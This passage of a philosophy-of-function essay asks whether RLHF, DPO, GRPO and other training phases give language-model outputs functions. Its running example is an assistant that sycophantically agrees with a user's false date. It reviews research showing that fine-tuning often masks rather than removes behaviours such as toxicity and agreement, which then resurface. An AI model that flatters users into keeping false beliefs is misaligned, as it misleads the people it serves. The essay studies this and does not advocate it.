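Garson argues that etiological theories are attractive because they separate functions from accidents, explain why a trait exists and allow for malfunction. A theory on which a trait can gain a function by outlasting its rivals, without being copied, does all of this too, so he considers the copying requirement arbitrary.

For Garson, however, a new function requires competition. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron often activates another, whether or not any other connection weakens. Garson thinks this at most amplifies a function the connection already had, because the connection hasn't beaten any rival. So it matters whether a phase of training makes a disposition beat its rivals or merely strengthens it.

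### What counts as a population

The words "within a population" are meant to keep rocks from having functions. Waves wear down the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but nobody thinks hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Kingsbury takes this example to show that selection requires repeated rounds of copying. Garson originally answered that scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others. Critics then imagined rocks that do affect each other, by colliding as they roll down a mountain or knocking together in a tumbler.

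In 2024, Garson revised the definition to exclude these cases. The members of a population must be of the same type and affect each other's prospects through their use of common resources. Two mice running for one food pellet qualify, since any food one eats is unavailable to the other. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one does not, because the rocks aren't using a common resource. The interaction can also be cooperative, as when an animal at a water hole drinks less than it needs and leaves more for the rest.

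Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, had already objected to making functions depend on interaction. Biologists disagree about what a population is, and their simplest models of natural selection leave interactions out. Two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates in plentiful broth need not affect each other, yet the faster one makes up a growing share of the total, and the biologist Richard Lewontin counted this as natural selection. Bourrat prefers to accept that the rocks have functions, but very weak ones. Selection among things that multiply can build on its earlier results until it produces an eye, whereas erosion only leaves fewer rocks. A trait's function would then be stronger or weaker depending on how much selection has changed the trait.

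Garson replies that a function shouldn't depend on where a researcher draws a boundary. Ecologists can treat the wolves of northern Idaho as a population, or those of all North America, but which wolves affect each other is a fact about the wolves. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, doubts that interaction sets the right boundary either. Two neurons in one animal compete with each other, but both depend on the animal's survival, so they also compete with the neurons of rival animals. Garson's new definition doesn't obviously exclude the rivals' neurons, which are the same type and depend on the same food. This is less of a problem for language models, because some training algorithms specify exactly which answers compete.

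### Rival answers and fixed text

In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers compete for reward. Kingsbury thinks learning by reward fits the definition of selection better than most learning does. For example, a pigeon in a box scratches the floor, pecks a button and does other things. Only pecking the button brings food, so the pigeon pecks it more often and does the other things less often.

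Developers sample a limited number of answers to each prompt, and only sampled answers can be rewarded. A disposition that produces more of those answers leaves fewer for its rivals. Places in the sample are therefore a common resource, rather like the water hole, which makes reinforcement learning a good candidate for a selection process even under Garson's stricter definition.

Selection by a later training phase may also satisfy philosophers who insist on copying. Kingsbury proposes that B is a copy of A only if they share properties, A causes B to exist, and B would have lacked some of those properties if A had lacked them. Suppose a reply that accepts a user's wrong date earns a high reward, and the resulting update leads the model to accept another user's wrong date. The first reply helped cause the second, and a high reward for a correction would have made a correction more likely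 instead. Kingsbury says these conditions aren't sufficient, so meeting them doesn't prove that the second reply is a copy.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, places the competition inside the network. A "cognitive pattern" is a computation that influences the model's actions in certain contexts, and reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns whose actions are rewarded. Competing patterns can then coexist in one set of weights, as synapses do in one brain. According to the post, training also favours patterns that pursue something merely correlated with being selected. If one pattern makes an assistant sound sure and another makes it accurate, and both lead to the same answers in training, the rewards alone would not show which effect the phase had favoured.

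Next-token training, including instruction tuning, involves no such contest. If the next word in the text is "Madrid", the update makes "Madrid" more likely, whatever the model would have written itself. This looks more like Hebb's rule than like the competition between the kittens' synapses.

Next-token training fits Garson's definition only on a lenient reading. The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to one, so "Madrid" gains only if other tokens lose. That resembles one of Garson's clearest cases, in which several nerve endings compete for a single muscle fibre and only one stays. But it is odd to call probability a resource, because a token's probability measures how well it is doing, whereas a resource such as water helps an animal survive.

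Mathematical likeness doesn't decide the matter. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection and gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, have a common structure. The starting point is the Price equation:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w·Δθ)

Here θ is a trait's value, Δθ is the change in that value within a variant, w is a variant's relative fitness, Cov is covariance and E is an average over the population. The first term covers change due to fitter variants becoming more common, and the second covers change in the variants themselves. An ordinary training run has only one set of parameters, so the covariance is zero and the entire change falls under the second term. Frank derives gradient descent from the population case by letting the variation shrink towards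 zero, so that a slope replaces the comparison between variants. The slope shows which small change would improve performance, even if no worse version ever existed. Millikan requires actual competitors for selection, so she could accept all of Frank's mathematics and still deny that gradient descent is selection.

Bourrat's graded view is more favourable to pretraining. Rocks are a marginal case because erosion never builds on its earlier results, but every training step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

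If pretraining is not selection, the view that it still counts loses its main premise, and preference training may be the first phase that could give agreement a function. A defender of that view could appeal instead to derived functions, which Roloff prefers for neurons. An octopus's brain probably has an evolved mechanism for strengthening connections that lead to successful behaviour. If attacking crabs has gone well, the connection behind the attacks derives its function from that mechanism and doesn't have to belong to any population. Likewise, engineers built next-token training to produce models that predict text, so the resulting dispositions could have the derived function of predicting text. But engineers also built RLHF to produce helpful assistants, so by the same reasoning an assistant that learned flattery from RLHF would have the function of being helpful and would be failing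 at it. This conclusion is close to the deployment view, and it makes functional deception harder to find.

A training phase's name does not determine whether it selects among outputs. Instruction tuning involves selection if developers sample ten answers from a model and use only the best one for training. DPO is an intermediate case. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method so that the model need not generate anything during fine-tuning. It updates the model more strongly when the model ranks a pair of answers in the wrong order. Ideally, both answers come from an earlier version of the same model. But developers may also reuse public collections of comparisons, so the raters' choices that shape the model may have been between other models' answers.

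### How reward combines with earlier training

Even where preference training does select, it starts from a model with established habits, and the standard method penalises moving away from them. In RLHF, developers try to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answering *x* with *y*. E is now the average over prompts and the new model's answers to them. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the version that came out of instruction tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] over the new model's answers, where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the new model answers *x* with *y*. The positive number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

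Rafailov and colleagues give the solution, π*, as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(*x*) is the sum of π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. So π*(y|x) is proportional to the reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. For any prompt, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z(*x*) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* maximises the quantity.

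In the earlier example of the user who believes that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1927, suppose that the reference model is 100 times less likely to agree than to correct the user, that agreeing earns 0.5 more reward, and that β is 0.1. Z(*x*) cancels when we compare the two replies, so the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148. The final odds are about 1.5 to 1 in favour of agreement, so agreement rises from 1% of replies to about 60%. If the reference model had been 10,000 times less likely to agree than to correct the user, the same reward would have left agreement at about 1.5%.

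In the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov and colleagues use to connect rewards with human choices, a reward difference of 0.5 means that people prefer the agreeable reply about 62% of the time. If β is small, a slight majority preference like this can make a rare reply the usual one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating a prior, the reference model, on evidence from the reward. They also explain that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, however unlikely those answers were before. The assistant would then agree every time, whether the initial odds against agreeing were 100 to 1 or 10,000 to 1. So the penalty is why earlier phases still affect how often each answer appears at the optimum.

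The formula also has the same form as a round of natural selection. In Frank's notation, a variant's new share of a population is its old share multiplied by its relative fitness. Here the old share is π_ref(*y*|*x*), and the relative fitness is exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)/Z(*x*). This doesn't prove that the process is selection, because erosion changes the proportions of hard and soft rocks in the same way. But we can use the formula to calculate how much of the assistant's agreement depends on the reward.

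### Do separate causes mean separate functions?

The two factors in the formula do not correspond to two functions, with π_ref representing predicting text and the reward representing winning approval. The reference model usually reflects instruction tuning as well as pretraining, and in the example it favoured correction by 100 to 1. Earlier training did make agreement possible, much as mutation supplies the variants that natural selection works on. If π_ref had given agreement a probability of zero, no reward could have produced it. But training could give a reply a function only by favouring it over its rivals, which is more than making it possible.

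A better test is how common agreement would be without the reward. In the first example, it would make up 1% of replies instead of 60%, so the reward accounts for about 59 in every 60 agreeing replies. In the second, agreement is still rare, but the reward accounts for an even larger share of it. So a rare output can still have a function, as female mimicry does in ruffs. But a reward difference of about 0.01 is enough to raise agreement from 90% to 91%, and it would account for very little of that agreement.

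The test measures how much the reward mattered, but not why raters gave it. Raters who liked the assistant's courtesy and raters who believed its false claim both contribute to the same number, *r*. Raters may also disagree about which answer is better. Korbak and colleagues report that in two well-known projects, the people comparing answers agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. To find out whether the assistant's agreement has the function of leaving false beliefs in place, one would have to study the raters' reasons, which the formula doesn't include.

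The model still corrects the user in 40% of replies, although the reward favoured agreement and the optimal model without the penalty would never do so. Correction remains because it was likely under the reference model and the penalty discourages the model from abandoning it. The later phase therefore maintains correction because it resembles what an earlier model did, not because it is accurate, and would also have maintained a falsehood that the reference model produced as often.

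Developers usually stop training before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often give much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. If correction survives only because training ended early, nothing was maintaining it, and more training would have removed it. Two assistants could therefore correct users equally often even though the last phase maintained correction in one and had not finished removing it in the other.

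The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. So if raters care whether the assistant agrees but not whether it writes "That's right" or "Correct", preference training doesn't explain why the assistant uses one phrase more often than the other.

Earlier and later phases may also favour opposite effects. Some philosophers think a theory of function should not allow a trait to have conflicting functions. Garson accepts such conflicts and argues that traditional theories allow them too, since selection can work at several levels. For example, selection among individual water striders may favour sexual aggression while selection among groups works against it. If an assistant's readiness to state dates was first selected for accuracy and later for pleasing people, it could have both functions. The reply about the bridge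 would then fulfil one by failing at the other.

### When all the answers are alike

The optimum is an ideal result in which the reward has affected every possible answer. Actual reinforcement learning depends on the answers the model happens to produce, so the lack of variation Schwartz described in biology can occur here too.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, shows this. The developer samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

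Suppose the assistant gives eight replies to the user who is wrong about the bridge. If all eight agree and each earns a reward of 1, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. The reward then doesn't change the model, though a penalty for moving away from the reference model still could. If seven replies agree and earn 1 while one corrects the user and earns 0, the average is 0.875 and the population standard deviation is about 0.33. Each agreeing reply then has an advantage of about +0.38, and the correction has about −2.65.

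An agreeing reply earned a reward of 1 in both groups, but training reinforced it only when the group also contained a lower-scoring correction. Garson requires this kind of dependence of a population. The algorithm compares exactly eight replies, so no researcher has to decide where the population ends. The result also fits Millikan's full definition, which Roloff sets out. For a character to have a function, it must have correlated with the relevant effect across a set that includes things without that character. A group of eight agreeing replies is not such a set. Likewise, the covariance between agreement and fitness in the Price equation is zero when every reply agrees.

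Reward models usually give fractional scores, so exact ties are rare, but training may still not select for agreement. Suppose eight agreeing replies score between 0.90 and 0.92 because raters slightly preferred longer answers. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages of ordinary size. The update then favours length rather than agreement, because all eight replies agree.

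A successful training phase reduces the variation that selection depends on. When the assistant agrees 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups of eight replies consist entirely of agreeing replies. When it agrees 99% of the time, about 92% do. Agreement would usually still keep its function under a modern-history theory, because about 770 of every 10,000 groups would contain a correction for training to penalise. If the assistant corrected users only once in 10,000 replies, about eight of every 10,000 groups would. Selection for agreement stops altogether only if the run is too short to include any corrections, and even then Griffiths's definition extends further back when variants are rare.

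*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that training after pretraining is enough to make a system more than a next-word predictor. This is plausible for the system as a whole, but for a particular disposition, the amount of later training matters less than whether that training included competing dispositions that earned different rewards.

### Pretraining inside a later phase

Later phases don't always replace the earlier kind of training. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, became worse at some standard language tests during RLHF. To counter this, the developers mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning by adding a term to the objective:

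E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(t)]

Here *t* is a piece of text from the pretraining collection, and γ sets the weight of the new term. That term is the ordinary next-token prediction objective, which increases when the model gives real text a higher probability. The same phase therefore rewarded both pleasing answers and accurate prediction.

The penalty and the pretraining term both limit how much the model changes. The penalty discourages differences from a fixed earlier version, while the pretraining term trains the model to predict text. If the earlier version had a habit that made it worse at prediction, the penalty would favor keeping the habit and the pretraining term would favor removing it.

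If next-token training counts as selection, under this recipe selection for predicting text was as recent as selection for approval. Even a modern-history theorist would then have to accept that some of the model's dispositions still had the older function. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* compares the change in what models are for to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when children started playing with it. The comparison would fit InstructGPT better if the company had kept selling Play-Doh for both uses.

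Agreement with mistaken users may still be an exception. The pretraining text consists mostly of ordinary documents, whereas this disposition appears when a user talks to an assistant. The mixed-in pretraining updates probably still select for grammar, but they would sustain the assistant's agreement only if the same machinery also helped the model predict those documents. A developer could test this by running the phase with and without the extra term and comparing how often the two models accept wrong dates. RLHF does not require the extra term, so a particular assistant's training may not have included it. Without it, the phase selects for prediction only indirectly, by penalising departures from a model that earlier training had made good at predicting text.

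## Whether later training removes earlier dispositions or masks them

An update that makes an assistant agree with mistaken users less often could remove whatever in the network produced the agreement, or it could mask it by leaving it in place and stopping it from affecting the answers. Foam packing masks a glass's fragility in this sense, because it keeps the glass from breaking without making it less fragile. The two resulting assistants might answer every test question alike, yet theories of function can treat them differently. On a theory without a time limit, an old function lasts until its line of descent breaks, so it would survive masking but not removal. Applying Griffiths's theory requires knowing how quickly a habit fades when nothing rewards it.

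A model's answers to a fixed set of questions cannot show whether later training removed an earlier disposition or masked it. Researchers have therefore compared the insides of models before and after fine-tuning, and measured how easily an old behaviour returns.

### A thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models simple enough for them to know what each had learned. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, and the letter was nearly always *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding one.

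Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model that could count *a*s to count *b*s. The model seems to have learned roughly to transform the result of its old ability without replacing it, and they call the added part a "wrapper". When fine-tuning used a low learning rate (which controls the size of each parameter adjustment), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*s and spoiled its counts of *b*s. A simple classifier could also still read the number of *a*s from the model's internal states. In some runs, a learning rate ten times higher changed the mechanism behind the old ability more.

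They found much the same in small models that wrote children's stories. Fine-tuning discouraged plot twists, but the models still carried information about twists internally. The models also relearned to write twists faster than models whose pretraining had included none. Any model can learn to write twists with enough training, but the faster relearning suggests that something had survived fine-tuning.

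Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for similar reuse in Llama-7B, a general-purpose language model. They told the model what was in each of seven boxes and asked it to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model was right 66% of the time. They traced this ability to 72 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the output of every other head with its average.

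The same 72 heads achieved 97% of the full accuracy of a version fine-tuned on conversations. In two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, they achieved 89% and 88%, while random sets of heads scored almost nothing. The arithmetic versions had also become better at the task, reaching 82% accuracy, and their own circuits were larger, each with 175 heads that roughly included the original 72. Fine-tuning had therefore kept the old mechanism and added to it.

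Fine-tuning improved this ability, so the result doesn't show what happens to a habit that training penalises. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied such a habit, the abusive language of OpenAI's early model GPT2-medium. They identified groups of parameters, which they call toxic vectors, that make abusive words more likely when the model's internal state activates them. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of abusive and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

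DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. Throughout the network, the parameters before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Small changes across many layers shifted the internal states so that they activated the toxic vectors less. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to produce abuse without removing it, and they were able to restore the behaviour.

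*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) makes a related claim about biases, that pretraining builds a mechanism for routing cues and later training tunes it. The paper also cites recent work in which models became better at using information in their prompts, largely by reusing existing mechanisms.

### Does fine-tuning wear off?

If later training adds only a thin wrapper, further training might easily remove it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, and compare this to the elasticity of a spring. Their theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset and a much smaller one, then slightly disturbed by training on a third. The model's fit to each of the first two datasets changes roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning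 data, the disturbance changes the fit to the fine-tuning data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

To test this, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and vice versa. Training later versions to imitate earlier ones produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

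They also trained models on examples of a desired behaviour and then on examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour lost it faster, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is weaker evidence of a return to pretraining than it may appear, because the later examples themselves pushed the models away from the desired behaviour. The theorem also assumes the model learned the datasets together, whereas real training phases happen in sequence.

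Still, the result suggests that two dispositions in one model can fade at very different rates. If so, the significant period, as Griffiths defines it, would be longer for a disposition firmly established in pretraining than for one that came from a short fine-tuning run.

### What chat training adds

The wrapper picture may suggest that fine-tuning creates almost nothing new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It used a crosscoder, which breaks down the internal states of both models into a shared list of features, each with a separate strength in each model. Earlier researchers had assumed that chat training introduced any feature with zero strength in the base model.

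Minder and colleagues found that the usual way of training a crosscoder could set a feature's strength to zero even when the base model had the feature. It could also list one feature as two. Most of the 3,176 features this method labelled "chat-only" were not specific to the chat model.

A better training method found features specific to the chat model, and they affected its behaviour. The researchers ran the chat model on the base model's internal states and added some of these features. Adding the half ranked most specific to chat reduced the difference from the chat model's normal predictions by 50% near the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half.

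One of these features becomes active when a user says something false. An assistant that agrees that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1927 may therefore still carry a signal that the date is wrong. Later training could teach it to correct users by making more use of that signal, without changing whatever makes it agree. This would be a form of masking, though Minder and colleagues did not test it. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so such a mask might also depend on the format of the conversation.

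The method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. So it shows that chat training changes more than a few connections, but not how much of the change comes from new features.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that in Qwen models, supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, introduced many specialised features and left a considerable share of the base model's features without a counterpart in the tuned model. It also reports that reinforcement learning introduced fewer features and largely preserved the old ones. The study used crosscoders, so a feature that seems to have disappeared may still exist in a form the method missed.

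### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Tests of behaviour show the same difference. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. They then tested the model on six measures of other skills. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had done much less damage to those skills, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

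The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's answers had changed on the *new* task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and E averages over prompts from the new task. The usual RLHF penalty reverses the order of the two models. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

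The size of the parameter change was a poor predictor, accounting for 34% to 58% in the image experiment, depending on how the researchers measured it. So DPO's small change to GPT2-medium's parameters does not by itself show that the model's old abilities survived. The better evidence is that the toxic vectors remained while the model activated them less.

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it works with answers the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues found that methods using the model's own answers caused less forgetting with or without bad examples, so learning from bad answers does not explain the difference. In their image experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers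 chose the correct labels closest to what the model already produced.

They also prove a result for rewards that are either 1 or 0. Among all distributions of answers that always earn the reward, the closest to the original is the original with the failing answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. Suppose an assistant agrees with a mistaken user 85% of the time, corrects the user politely 10% of the time and does so bluntly 5% of the time. If only corrections earn the reward, the closest assistant that always earns it corrects the user politely two-thirds of the time and bluntly one-third of the time. The result doesn't establish whether training dismantles the network's machinery for agreement or merely blocks it.

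Reinforcement learning also fits the definition of selection best, since a model's own answers compete for reward. So the phase that most plausibly gives outputs new functions may also disturb older mechanisms least. On a modern-history theory, a long phase of reinforcement learning could end an old function while leaving the mechanism behind it almost unchanged. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured skills that the new task did not involve, and a habit that the reward directly penalises might weaken more.

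### Lost or only out of reach

A model that performs worse after further training has not necessarily lost what it learned earlier. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

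To check whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining included none of the tested facts, so correct answers had to come from facts the model still stored. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% even when the retraining was done at the end of training on the new people. They conclude that the model had mostly lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

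Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how this can happen. They looked at the scores that a small model gives to possible answers, and divided the change in those scores into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

z_a(t) is the set of scores for old fact *a* after *t* steps of new training, c(t) is the average change for all old facts of the same kind, and v_a(t) is the remainder specific to that fact. If the old answers were one group of cities and the new answers are another, training raises the scores of the new group for every question. The new cities then score higher than the old ones, although the order of the old cities relative to one another hardly changes.

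Subtracting the shared shift, c(t), removed the sudden collapse completely and left only a slow decline due to the individual changes, v_a(t). The shared shift had hidden the old facts, and the individual changes were gradually erasing them. In some runs the shift reversed by itself once the model had learned the new facts, so old answers came back even though the model never saw them again.

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Its old facts partly returned when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and home towns. They did not return when the new facts were about real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. The shared shift kept helping the model guess manufacturers, so training never reversed it. Yet removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts. Later training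 can therefore mask what a model learned earlier, without removing it, for as long as that training continues.

The comparison is loose because agreement with users is not a stored fact. But an update that rewards corrections in many kinds of conversation could produce a similar shared shift away from agreement in general. A particular habit of agreeing, say about historical dates, might remain but be masked by that shift.

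Later training does seem to remove some of what a model learned earlier. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model with little spare capacity cannot learn new information without overwriting old knowledge. When the model had enough capacity, training it on text it had generated almost eliminated forgetting.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes a rule that disappeared during pretraining once the data stopped supporting it. Adding supporting examples did not reliably restore the rule, whether they were added early, late or evenly throughout. In one run, the rule returned completely while the extra examples lasted, then collapsed again when they stopped. This resembles a trait that needs maintenance selection to persist. But the tests of the internal mechanism were inconclusive, so some trace of the rule may have remained.

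### How long would an unrewarded habit last?

Applied to training, Griffiths's significant period is the number of steps it would take for a disposition to weaken noticeably if training neither rewarded nor penalised it. A penalised disposition will usually fade faster than this.

One possible cause of fading is weight decay, a feature of the widely used training procedure AdamW. At each step, AdamW shrinks every parameter it applies to by a small proportion and then makes the adjustment that the training data call for:

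w_t = (1 − ηλ) · w_(t−1) − η · g_t

Here w_t is a parameter after step *t*, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay setting, and g_t is the adjustment from the data. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that the parameter is in effect an average of past adjustments, weighted toward recent ones, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. If the data produce no adjustments for *T* steps, the fraction of the parameter left is about e^(−Tηλ).

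For language models, Zheng and colleagues give 0.000001 to 0.00001 as the usual range of learning rates. Jain and colleagues put fine-tuning rates one to three orders of magnitude below pretraining rates. A typical weight decay setting for fine-tuning is harder to establish. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) assumes 0.1 for the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 405B, and this section uses the same value as an example. A fine-tuning run with less decay would shrink the parameters even more slowly.

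With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the decay timescale is 1/(0.00001 × 0.1), or one million steps. After 3,000 steps, an otherwise untouched parameter has shrunk by about 0.3% (to e^(−0.003) of its original value). Shrinking it by half would take about 693,000 steps. If decay were the only way to lose a disposition, hardly any fine-tuning run would be long enough to end an old function on Griffiths's definition.

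Weight decay does not necessarily make a model forget, because its parameters can shrink a lot without changing what it does. Wang and Aitchison's theorem concerns idealised networks whose output stays the same when every parameter shrinks by the same proportion. Real models only approximate this property.

Most forgetting in fine-tuning comes from interference, in which adjustments that help with new data disturb the parameters behind old behaviour. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by about 90 percentage points in 150 steps. At their starting learning rate, even a weight decay of 0.1 would have shrunk an otherwise untouched parameter by less than 0.01% in that time.

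Bordt and colleagues separated the effects of weight decay and new training data on forgetting during pretraining. They inserted test questions into the training data, repeating some of them 144 times, and then tracked how the model's advantage on those questions disappeared. The advantage disappeared faster than weight decay alone would predict, and it disappeared even without weight decay. When the model kept training on the same limited text instead of new text, some of the advantage remained. More weight decay did speed up forgetting, and learning rates in pretraining are high enough for this to matter. Wang and Aitchison pretrained a small language model at a learning rate of 0.0006, and at that rate a weight decay of 0.1 gives a timescale of about 17,000 steps.

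Bordt and colleagues estimate that the direct contribution of the first 40% of updates to OLMo-7B had decayed to almost nothing by the end of pretraining. Those updates still affected how training proceeded afterwards. An ability that appears early, such as grammar, presumably lasts because later text keeps reinforcing it. If next-token training counts as selection, this reinforcement is maintenance selection, and a modern-history theorist could apply the time limit within pretraining as well as after it.

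Interference depends on the new data, so no single period applies to all habits. Developers could estimate the period for agreement by running a control version of the update, with the same amount of training but no reward or penalty for agreeing. Suppose the rate of agreement with mistaken users falls from 60% to 54% in 3,000 steps. If it keeps falling at the same proportional rate, it will take nearly 20,000 steps to halve, so a 3,000-step update is too short to end the habit's old function. If it instead falls to 6%, it halves about every 900 steps, and 3,000 steps may well be enough.

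Masking complicates this estimate because a habit can vanish from a model's answers within 150 steps while the machinery behind it lasts much longer. The period therefore depends on whether we measure the answers or the machinery. For the function of an *output*, it seems better to measure how fast the behaviour fades, since an output disposition is a tendency to give certain answers. But the measurement should continue past any initial collapse, because Palit and colleagues' models lost some answers and later recovered them.

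### Intact but suppressed

A mechanism can outlast its function, so the survival of an old mechanism after later training does not show that its old function survived. The toxic vectors in GPT2-medium could be vestigial, like the human appendix. Heavy use of an old mechanism does not show that it still has its old function either, because it may now be used for something new. Feathers, for example, once kept animals warm and now also help birds fly.

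Suppose preference training once rewarded an assistant for agreeing partly because agreement left raters' false beliefs in place. A later update blocked the agreement but left the mechanism that produced it intact. An oddly worded message then gets past the block, and the assistant accepts 1927 as the bridge's opening date.

Under a theory of function that sets no limit on how long ago selection occurred, the reply is functionally deceptive, because masking does not break the disposition's line of descent. The evidence for masking matters most to this theory because it implies that fine-tuning seldom ends functions.

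Among modern-history theorists, Godfrey-Smith asks whether recent selection favoured agreement, and Griffiths asks whether the update lasted long enough for an unrewarded habit to fade. After a long enough update, both would call the reply an error and agreement a vestige, even if the machinery that produces agreement is well preserved.

Under the continuing-usefulness theory, the verdict is less stable. While the block holds, agreement contributes nothing, so in time it becomes a vestige. But because the past selection still counts, agreement would regain its old function without new selection if the block began to fail regularly and leaving users misinformed again helped the assistant succeed.

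On Williams's deployment view, blocked machinery has a function only if it contributes to something people use the assistant for. On the same view, the stray reply is a malfunction if the company wants only correct answers.

These verdicts concern the disposition to agree, and parts of the mechanism behind it may have other functions. An assistant has to work out what users believe both to agree with them and to correct them tactfully. If the update favoured tactful corrections, it may have given the component that infers users' beliefs a new function while blocking agreement, one of the habits that used to depend on it. Evidence that this component is active therefore doesn't show that agreement still has a function.

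The block can have a function too. If the update selected it for preventing agreement with false claims, it failed at that function when the odd message got past it. Modern-history theorists can therefore say that the block malfunctioned when the assistant accepted the wrong date, even if they regard the assistant's agreement as a vestige.

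## Which training phases produce and sustain misleading outputs

One training phase can produce a misleading habit and another can sustain it. The habit originates in the phase where it first appears. A later phase maintains it if the habit would have become rarer without that phase's rewards. A habit can also persist without being maintained, because training has not yet removed it. The difference between maintained habits and those that merely persist matters most to modern-history theorists, for whom a habit that nothing has recently maintained is becoming a vestige.

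Comparing a model's behavior before and after a training phase shows more about where the behavior came from than about what maintains it. Suppose an assistant accepts users' mistakes 75% of the time both before and after preference training, but the same amount of training with no reward for agreement would have lowered the rate to 50%. The reward then maintained a third of the agreement, even though the measured rate didn't change. Few published studies include a control without the reward, so conclusions about maintenance usually depend on inference.

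### Guessing when unsure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, to pretraining and attributes their persistence to the way developers grade models.

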